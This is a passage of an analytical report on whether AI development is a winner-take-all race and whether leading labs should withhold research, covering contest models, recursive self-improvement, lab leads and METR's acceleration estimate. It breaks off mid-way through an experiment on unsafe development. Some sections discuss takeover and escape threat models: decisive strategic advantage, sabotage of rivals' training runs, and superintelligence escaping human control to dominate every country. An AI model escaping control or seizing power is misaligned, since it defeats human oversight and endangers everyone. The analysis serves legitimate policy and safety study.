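# Is AI development a winner-take-all race, and should leading labs withhold their research?

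## The argument for withholding research, and the terms it uses

An AI race is a competition between developers to be the first to build advanced artificial intelligence. EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry, groups it with other technology races, in which the first team to develop a technology gets all or most of its benefits. Such contests are usually called winner-take-all. People disagree about whether AI development is winner-take-all, but a company that thinks it is, and thinks it is ahead, has an obvious reason to stop telling its rivals how its models work. Some people in and around the leading AI companies conclude that those companies should withhold their research for this reason.

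The idea is about as old as those companies. Palladium's critical essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds "a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game" in the early writings of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who now run Anthropic and OpenAI. In a January 2016 email published by Internal Tech Emails, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in what AI can do. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, although sharing was still the right strategy for the time being. OpenAI (2024) released part of the email, along with Elon Musk's reply of "Yup", in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*.

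Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the fullest statement of the argument in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the history of the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1939 a group of physicists tried to persuade Niels Bohr that they should keep studying fission but hide the results from Nazi Germany. Bohr answered that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner thinks the physicists who wanted secrecy were right, and that AI companies are now in the same position as those physicists.

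### Who is racing, and what a lead is

Three American companies lead AI development at the end of 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while the American leaders mostly keep their parameters private.

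The ranking of the leading models changes every few months. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Meta's best model scored 48, and no Google model was among the top six listed. Artificial Analysis reported that by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the index, and Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models in quick succession.

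All these companies are frontier labs to the extent that they train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A lead is the time, in months, between one developer reaching a given capability and another reaching it. The later developer is a follower, whether it got there by its own work or by imitation, and the same interval is its lag. Test points can't replace months as the measure because a follower may take a few weeks or most of a year to close a five-point gap.

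In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1 with a lag of 175 days. On December 3, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind, up from 64 only because another 29 days had passed since its release.

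Such figures are based on when a capability was publicly released, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters because a lab deciding what to publish cares how far ahead its best internal model is, which outsiders can rarely see.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the case for withholding goes as follows.

1. AI development has a finish line, a point after which nobody can catch whoever passed it first.
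2. Passing the line eliminates the developers still short of it, commercially or by force.
3. A leader can hold a lead of the size labs now have until it reaches the line.
4. Publishing research would shorten that lead noticeably.
5. It matters, to the lab or to the world, which developer wins.

Therefore a leading lab should withhold its research.

People who believe in a finish line usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. The first developer to start this process would pull away from everyone else. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz states the general thesis that the first actor with powerful enough AI can make itself the main arbiter of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that actor's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough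 to dominate all rivals. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. An essay in Lawfare argues that there is no finish line at all unless the leader is prepared to conquer a peaceful competitor.

The first two premises are easy to confuse but should be kept separate. A leader might pull permanently ahead while its followers stay in business by selling slightly worse models at lower prices. Coming second would then be disappointing but survivable, so a lab would risk much less by publishing its research.

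The trouble with the third premise is that it concerns present leads, which are a matter of months. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American labs would by default be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. Anthropic, in a May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, concedes that Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence. HODL FM reported that Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States and its allies tighten export controls on chips and curb distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. So the leads that advocates consider worth protecting are often leads they hope to have.

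Aschenbrenner supports the fourth premise with a calculation. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute (chips, data centres and electricity). He estimates this gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, two years of secret improvements are worth ten times as much compute, and four years a hundred times. If he is roughly right, giving away these methods helps Chinese labs far more than export controls hinder them, since he estimates that the controls raise their computing costs perhaps threefold.

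His worry, though, is mostly about theft and careless talk. He says the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances in 2024, while thousands of people had access to the important secrets and some talked about them at parties. A lab that stops publishing but changes nothing else may protect very little. The fourth premise therefore has to be about what publication adds to what rivals would have learned anyway, through departing staff, espionage or their own experiments.

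The first four premises are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine, even if much of the evidence on the first two does not exist yet. The fifth is a value judgement that includes a factual claim about how different winners would behave. People hold it for different reasons. A shareholder wants a particular company to win. Anthropic wants democracies to lead because they would shape the rules that govern AI. Situational Awareness adds that a country one or two years ahead has time to slow down and be careful near the end, while a lead of one or two months is too short for that.

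These grounds support different policies. Someone who wants the United States ahead of China, but has no preference between Anthropic and OpenAI, has no reason to want the two to hide their methods from each other. That person might even want them to pool their research and keep it secret from outsiders. Only the shareholder's version of the fifth premise directly favours keeping secrets from every other lab. Ordinary publication reaches domestic and foreign rivals alike, which is partly why people who hold quite different versions of the premise all recommend withholding research.

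The premises also don't fully establish the conclusion. Withholding research has disadvantages, such as losing the help of outside researchers who would have found mistakes or built on the work. Somebody could accept all five premises and still publish if the lead at stake were small enough and the outside help valuable enough. How small the lead would have to be depends on how much a month's lead is worth.

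### Winner-take-all as a matter of degree

People tend to argue about whether the AI race is winner-take-all as if the answer had to be yes or no. Economic models of contests allow for everything in between. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a standard formula. Suppose three labs arrive at the decisive capability at dates T₁, T₂ and T₃, measured in months. The first lab's chance of winning the prize is

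p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / [e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃)]

where κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the contest sensitivity: how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving a month earlier. Divide one lab's chance by another's and most of the formula cancels. What remains is e^(κ × head start). In other words, a lab's odds against any one rival grow by a factor of e^κ for every month it is ahead.

If a lab is four months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning is e^(4κ) / (e^(4κ) + 2). Four months is also the average lag that Epoch AI, a research group, measured for the best open-weight models in the first part of 2026.

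- At κ = 0 this is 1/3. The prize is a lottery with three tickets, and the lead is worth nothing.
- At κ = 0.075, e^(0.3) is about 1.35, and the leader wins about 40 percent of the time. This is the value that Gan fitted so that the labs in the model would choose an assumed pace of research; it is not a measurement.
- At κ = 1, e^4 is about 54.6, and the leader wins about 96 percent of the time.

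As κ grows further the first to arrive wins almost certainly, however small its lead, and this limit is what winner-take-all means in the strict sense. Middling values describe a market in which being first helps without settling the matter, for instance because customers can switch to a later model. The same formula gives the leader's chance for other head starts:

| Head start over two level rivals | κ = 0 | κ = 0.075 | κ = 1 | κ = 3 |
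|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 35% | 58% | 91% |
| 2 months | 33% | 37% | 79% | over 99% |
| 4 months | 33% | 40% | 96% | over 99% |
| 12 months | 33% | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |

Suppose that publishing would cut the lead from four months to two. At κ = 0.075 the leader gives up less than four percentage points, which a lab might well accept in exchange for outside help with its research. At κ = 1 it gives up about 18, but at κ = 3 it gives up less than one, because a two-month lead is already enough. Shortening the lead therefore does the most harm at intermediate values of κ. In a strict winner-take-all race, any lead is enough to win, however short, so publishing hurts the leader only if it lets a rival overtake.

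That last result depends on the simplifying assumption that arrival dates are fixed, and Gan does not separately model luck in research breakthroughs. A real lab does not know when its rivals will arrive, so it has reason to want a margin even when only the order of arrival matters.

The formula also depends only on the differences between labs' arrival dates, so if every lab arrives a month sooner, nobody's odds change. Publishing a method therefore lowers the leader's odds only to the extent that it speeds up followers more than the leader.

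The value of κ also depends on the prize. Gan is writing about commercial leadership. Aschenbrenner is writing about military power, and thinks a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive, which implies a much higher κ. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call a similar quantity "decisiveness" in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, where the case for making capabilities public knowledge gets stronger as decisiveness falls. Two people who disagree about secrecy may be talking about different prizes without noticing.

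### Five things a lab can disclose

The word "research" in the conclusion is too broad to base a decision on. A lab can publish its training methods, capability results, safety methods, evidence of danger, or model weights. Some of these are know-how, which other people can use to do something themselves, and some are signs of progress, which show how far the lab has got but not how it got there.

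Training methods are the clearest example of know-how. They include the design of the model, the code that trains it, and scaling curves, which plot how performance improves as a developer spends more compute. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an extreme case in which everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and can run the same experiments. The post favors this because it would make AI far easier to govern, but under the five premises it would be the worst thing a leader could do.

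Safety methods are also know-how. They include techniques for making a model follow instructions, detecting when it deceives, and working out what goes on inside it. Gan notes that publishing safety findings has different effects from publishing capability findings. If a rival trains its models more safely because of a leader's paper, the leader may lose none of its lead, and everyone is a little safer. But the two kinds of findings overlap, since a method for finding out why a model fails at a task can also help someone build a model that succeeds.

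Model weights give whoever has them a capability that is ready to run, but no explanation of how it was produced. This report groups them with know-how because they let others do what the leader can do, though they also reveal exactly how far the leader has got. Situational Awareness treats weights and "algorithmic secrets" as separate assets that need protection at different times. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not have helped China much, but that the methods already needed guarding. He argued that weights would become the greater danger once a model could do AI research on its own, because a country that had been far behind could then use a stolen copy to start its own cycle of AI self-improvement.

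Capability results are signs of progress, such as test scores, demonstrations and product launches. Followers can learn from them that something is possible and roughly how far behind they are, but not how to do it. They may respond by working faster or by giving up.

Evidence that a model is dangerous is usually also a sign of progress, because a dangerous ability is still an ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. This is a warning to anyone who runs a browser, but a rival lab would also read it as a capability result. A lab that finds something similar in an unreleased model has to decide whether to warn the public, knowing that competitors will learn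 from the warning how good the model is.

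## Whether the race has a finish line

The case for withholding research begins with the premise that AI development has a finish line. Some people who accept this premise place the line at the first human-level AI, others at the start of recursive self-improvement, and others at the point when one developer or country becomes strong enough to dominate everyone else. Unlike runners, AI developers have not agreed on where their race ends, so reaching one of these points first would end the race only if it stopped the other developers from getting there or made getting there worthless.

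### Human-level AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Governments and companies often name AGI as the goal. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI.

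One company reaching AGI does not by itself stop its rivals from reaching it too. A company that gets there three months later can still sell AGI or use it for its own research. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, contrast this with the space race, which had an obvious end when someone planted a flag on the Moon. People might not even agree on when AGI arrives. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think it already has. If those writers are right, AGI was clearly not a finish line, since several companies are still overtaking one another.

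People who treat AGI as the finish line usually do so because of what would follow it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts described by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Such a speed-up would settle the race only if it helped the leader more than the followers.

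### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger candidate for a finish line because the lab that reaches it first could also start to progress faster than its rivals. Anthropic uses the term in *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human involvement. "We are not there yet," the company writes, and it does not think the outcome is inevitable.

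The point at which a lab crossed this line would be hard to identify, because AI is taking over research one part at a time. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97 percent, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic thought humans still had an advantage in deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

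The best-known arguments that self-improvement locks in a lead come from people who expect self-improvement soon. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Dario Amodei wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, a country might be able to turn a temporary lead into a durable one. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this might happen at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has similarly argued that if economic growth feeds on itself strongly enough, a country that starts ahead could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody.

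Applied to a lab, the argument is roughly that once AI does most of the research, the lab with the best AI has the best researchers and can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. They produce the next model sooner than a rival's weaker researchers could. The better model earns more money, which buys more chips to run more researchers. As this cycle repeats, an initial gap of a few months keeps growing, and the follower can lose even if it makes no mistakes.

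At least one leading lab seems to take the stakes this seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. He interprets them to mean that "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, self-improvement would be necessary for staying in the race, but the first lab to achieve it would not necessarily win, because three labs might all achieve it within a few months of each other.

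### What a three-month lag is worth

How much self-improvement helps the leader depends on whether the follower is merely later or also slower. Suppose first that it is merely later. Capability doubles every D months, and the follower travels the same path as the leader, L months behind. At any moment the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. A three-month lag gives these ratios:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
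|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3 months |
| half a month | 64 times | 3 months |

As progress speeds up, the same lag means a much larger difference in capability, but the follower still arrives three months later in every row.

Capability here can mean any measure that doubles, such as the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the old rate, a lab three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.35 times as long as its follower could. At the current rate it can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, which is a useful advantage but hardly enough to win the race.

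Advocates of lock-in often expect something more extreme, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months, the second three months, the third a month and a half, and so on, and the follower takes the same path three months later. The leader starts out 1.25 times as capable as the follower. It is twice as capable after nine months and four times as capable after eleven. The ratio then approaches infinity as the first year ends, which no real process can do. Chips, electricity or undiscovered ideas would run short first. If both labs face the same limit, the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the gap closes again.

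The lag itself grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every month and the follower every two months, again starting three months apart. After six months, the leader is 64 times as capable as it was at the start. The follower needs fifteen months to reach that level, so its lag has grown from three months to nine. This kind of growth could shut rivals out, but it requires a reason for the follower to be slower, such as having fewer chips, worse AI researchers or no access to the leader's methods. Secrecy could contribute to the last two, since a lab can keep its best models and its methods to itself.

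If the follower improves just as fast but starts three months later, self-improvement won't lock in the lead unless the leader uses those months to hold its competitors back. It could sign contracts for most of the available chips, persuade a government to restrict its competitors, sabotage their training runs, or help its own government threaten theirs. The eightfold advantage in the table matters because it might make such actions possible. Anyone who claims that self-improvement ends the race should explain either why followers would improve more slowly or what the leader would do to stop them.

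### Building on the leader's own model

Parker Whitfill objects to the first of these answers because a follower may not have to use worse AI researchers if the leader sells access to its models.

A leader might use its sixth model to build its seventh, use the seventh to build its eighth, and then sell access to the eighth. A fast follower could buy that access and use the eighth to build a ninth. This differs from distillation because the follower uses the leader's model to do research. The follower would then be ahead, and would have spent far less on research because it never had to develop the seventh or eighth itself. On this view, self-improvement could make leads harder to hold, since competitors can use each released model to do their own research.

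The example makes overtaking look a little too easy. The leader has the eighth model first and can start work on the ninth while still testing the eighth for release. If testing takes two months, the leader gets a two-month head start on every generation. The follower would also need good training data and enough chips to train the ninth model. The eighth model might be an excellent researcher without knowing the private methods its developer used. A more cautious version of Whitfill's conclusion is that, if the follower has comparable resources, the lag cannot grow much beyond the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

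The leader can control that delay. A lab could keep its best general model for its own research and sell weaker ones, or sell strong models that work only in narrow fields. It could sell the products of its AI's research instead of access to the AI itself. It could also limit each customer's usage, which would work if AI research takes a lot of compute. Whitfill questions whether a developer could legally or technically stop its model from helping competitors, but a developer could avoid that problem by never releasing the model.

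AI companies already have unreleased models more powerful than the ones the public can use, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But holding models back for longer is expensive. A lab needs customers and investors, and if its rivals are about as good, it will lose customers to them by selling only its second-best model. A lab that is far ahead can sell an old model and still have the best one on the market. Keeping models internal is therefore easiest for a developer that already has a large lead, and much harder for one that hopes to turn a small lead into a large one.

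An unreleased model would still be vulnerable to the kind of theft that worries Aschenbrenner. *AI 2027* includes such a theft. A member of its team has since said that the real race is closer than they had realised, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months in a few years' time.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. Gaining it would be a finish line, because the holder could prevent anyone else from competing. It is an open question whether a lead of months could produce such an advantage.

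Bostrom's answer depends on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks and the second-best project is three months behind, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, several projects will probably go through it together. Recursive self-improvement makes a short takeoff more plausible, which connects the second and third candidates.

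According to Arbel and Tokson, to dominate its rival the leader would then have to conquer it, destroy its ability ever to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. The second option would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring. They consider all three catastrophic and think that politicians who talk about winning should say openly if this is what they mean.

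A nuclear-armed rival makes each of them harder. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that lets no missile through, either of which would remove the rival's ability to retaliate. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks the rival could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so a cyberattack could not easily disable them. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any advantage the leader had.

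A short lead in AI may also end before the leader can turn it into weapons. An eightfold advantage in AI capability does not give a country eight times as many missiles. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. If a country needs two years to build a missile shield and its rival is three months behind in AI, the rival will have similar AI for most of the construction period. A cyberattack on data centres would need no factories and might be possible within three months. For a short lead to be decisive, the leader needs either a weapon it can use almost immediately or an industrial base that AI has also made much faster.

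The prospect of a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if nobody obtains one. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Arbel and Tokson similarly expect that a country might prefer to use its weapons if it believes a rival is about to make them useless.

The military argument concerns states. A company racing another company in the same country has no army, and its government would presumably object to an attack on a competitor. Someone who wants OpenAI to hide its methods from Anthropic therefore can't rely much on this argument, unless they think one of the companies might become more powerful than the government.

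### Two reasons to doubt that arriving first wins

Arbel and Tokson mainly argue that AI competition goes on indefinitely and that a temporary lead brings small rewards. They say AI knowledge leaks so readily that a country that speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too. They consider self-improving AI a possible exception, but say it would create a durable lead only if its returns were exponential. Otherwise, competitors would catch up as soon as their own systems began improving themselves. They doubt the returns would be exponential, because most technologies have diminishing returns and because AI development will eventually run into limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where American labs may be at a disadvantage.

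The lag example shows that exponential returns alone don't lock anybody out, because two labs on the same exponential path stay the same number of months apart and keep the same capability ratio. But a follower that enters the cycle three months late stays three months late until the leader slows down.

Their point about physical limits is more persuasive. A shortage of chips or power would slow the leader first and give followers time to close the gap. Anthropic lists energy and chip fabrication among the possible limits on progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely. But limits help followers only if they arrive soon enough, and they may come too late if self-improvement has already increased the leader's capability a hundredfold.

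Arbel and Tokson also cite scaling laws, under which performance improves more slowly than compute grows. These laws are weaker evidence because they describe what happens when a developer adds compute to a given training method, while AI researchers would be looking for better methods.

They accept that a country with superintelligence might gain enormous strategic advantages, but they argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe, so racing to build one is "a race toward a brick wall". In this most extreme case, they no longer deny that the race has a finish line and argue instead that nobody should want to reach it first.

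*AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), by Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, devotes its whole argument to that second point. Grace says that a situation isn't a race just because people are racing. If chess champions play chess when all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake however hard they play. Whether AI development is a race likewise depends on what developers gain by going fast.

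Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' hurry is no evidence of what is inside. Grace adds that, with AI, people are fairly sure the horse contains agents of some sort but not at all sure of their loyalty.

This objection does not dispute how self-improvement works. Grace could accept that no rival would ever catch the first developer to start the process and still deny that the developer had won, since its AI might be in charge instead. Faster self-improvement also strengthens the objection, because the developer has less time to examine each model before that model builds the next. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on international relations, raise the same worry that a superintelligence could escape human control and dominate every country,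 including the one that built it.

One reply is that someone will build potentially dangerous AI anyway, so it had better be the most careful developer. Aschenbrenner argues that only a long lead leaves time for care, but using that time shrinks the lead. If capability doubles every month, a developer with a three-month lead that pauses for three months gives up its entire eightfold advantage. A developer that refuses to pause gains no safety from being ahead. The argument therefore supports protecting a lead only if the leader would use it to pause.

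Grace's argument undermines the habit of using the race to justify going faster in ways that harm others, and of giving up on coordination because rivals supposedly have too much to lose by stopping. It is also not a case for publishing. If the horses are dangerous, helping other cities build them is a bad idea whether or not there is a race.

### What is known about the speed-up so far

The evidence on self-improvement was almost entirely theoretical until November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

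METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

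METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This is a real sign that AI is speeding up its own development, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers reported early signs that this might change soon.

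Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods, and only the second is speeding up. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must improve at more than twice their old rate, and Cotra estimates two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't speed up, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the present figure may be about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

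Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against diminishing returns stopping the process almost immediately, but we can infer little from it about the year after.

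None of these figures reveals whether Anthropic is pulling away, because METR measured the company against its own past. Take a leader that is three months ahead at the old pace of progress, and suppose the 1.9-fold speed-up then lasts for a year. The follower's lag at the end depends on who else gets it:

| Who speeds up | Follower's lag after a year |
|---|---|
| Only the leader | almost 14 months |
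| Both, but the follower three months later, when its own models are good enough | 3 months |
| Both at the same time, for instance because both can use the same models | about 1.6 months |

In the last case the capability gap stays the same, but the follower covers it almost twice as fast. This is a milder form of what Whitfill describes. The finding about Anthropic is therefore consistent with either a lead that more than quadruples or one that shrinks by nearly half.

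There is little evidence about which case applies. Anthropic and OpenAI had equal scores on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, which would be odd if only Anthropic had been speeding up for a year, but the index covers only released models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when its internal models are included, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from one jump. If other labs' internal models have made similar progress, outsiders can't see it. When METR used models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

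An earlier acceleration shows that AI progress can speed up without self-improvement and without the gains staying with one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures. The cause is apparently reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models, which several developers now make, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

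Anthropic has since gone further than METR did. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and on November 10, 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

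A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but they show how close the judgement is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they were not.

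Anthropic's expectation of further acceleration matters most for a lock-in, because a lead grows dramatically only if the speed-up continues. Outsiders can't check that expectation, since the company has not said which future models it means, how much it expects them to speed up its research, or when. Like METR's estimate, the threshold measures Anthropic against its own past, so two labs could cross it in the same month without the gap between them growing.

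## Whether developers that fall behind are eliminated

The second premise of the case for withholding is that a lab that falls behind will be eliminated. Leaving aside an attack by the leader or its government, a lab could be eliminated in three ways. It could decide that catching up isn't worth the cost, it could run out of money while trying, or customers could all settle on one other supplier. The first two are separate because a rich company can quit a race it could easily afford, and a lab with excellent models and determined staff can still go bankrupt.

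### Giving up

Economists have studied the decision to quit since the early 1980s, mostly with models of patent races, in which two firms do research and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with a market that can support one firm but not two. A firm's chance of making the discovery in a given month, μ, grows with the time it has spent on research, and neither firm can speed up. If the patent is worth V and a month of research costs c, a firm expects to gain μV − c that month. This is negative at first and becomes positive with experience.

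Suppose firm A starts a week before firm B. If both continue, A will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a competitor. A will never quit after that, so B will have to, because it will still expect a loss. B can foresee this on its first day, so it quits immediately to avoid wasting money. It does so whatever the size of A's head start, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as A's.

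This result holds only if the market is too small for both firms and B cannot get ahead of A in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues' second model splits the research into a preliminary invention and a final one, so B can get ahead if it is lucky and makes the preliminary invention first. A may then be the one to quit. The possibility of leapfrogging can keep both firms in the race for a while, even though they would lose money if both stayed in indefinitely.

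The third model has no element of luck, but each firm learns what the other has done only after a delay. In each period a firm can take one step, take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, or do nothing. A follower that is two or more steps behind quits. A follower that is one step behind can draw level by taking two steps if the leader takes only one, so each firm has to make its choices unpredictable.

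For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total steps wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. The leader then takes one step 60 percent of the time and adds a second to be safe 40 percent of the time. The follower quits 60 percent of the time and takes both steps the other 40 percent. The follower quits at a smaller gap when the delay is shorter.

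AI development resembles the second and third models more than the first. A trailing lab can discover a better training method before the leader does or spend more to go faster, and labs see their rivals' products but not their unreleased models. This suggests that a lab slightly behind should keep competing and that one far behind should quit. We can't tell from the models how many months count as "far behind."

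A follower may also slow down without quitting. In Harris and Vickers' *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro find the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). Economists call this the discouragement effect. It could turn a small gap into a large one, because a lab that invests less after falling behind will fall further behind. In Harris and Vickers' earlier *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves as if it had no rival.

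A follower that hasn't yet given up may gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which each firm chooses between steady progress and a risky project that could move it forward or set it back. Only the firm in front can win at any given moment, so a follower gets nothing by merely keeping pace. A follower that is modestly behind chooses the risky project, however poor its average return, but quits once the gap is large enough. If the risky project has a slightly better average return than steady work, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to quitting, in the hope of making it quit.

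The larger the prize relative to the cost of staying in, the further behind a follower falls before it quits. If the winner of the AI race will get an enormous prize, followers should therefore stay in longer and take bigger risks. But Liu's model sets no limit on firms' budgets, and a real lab may be unable to pay to continue even if it wants to.

### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and told them they ran competing companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of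 being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

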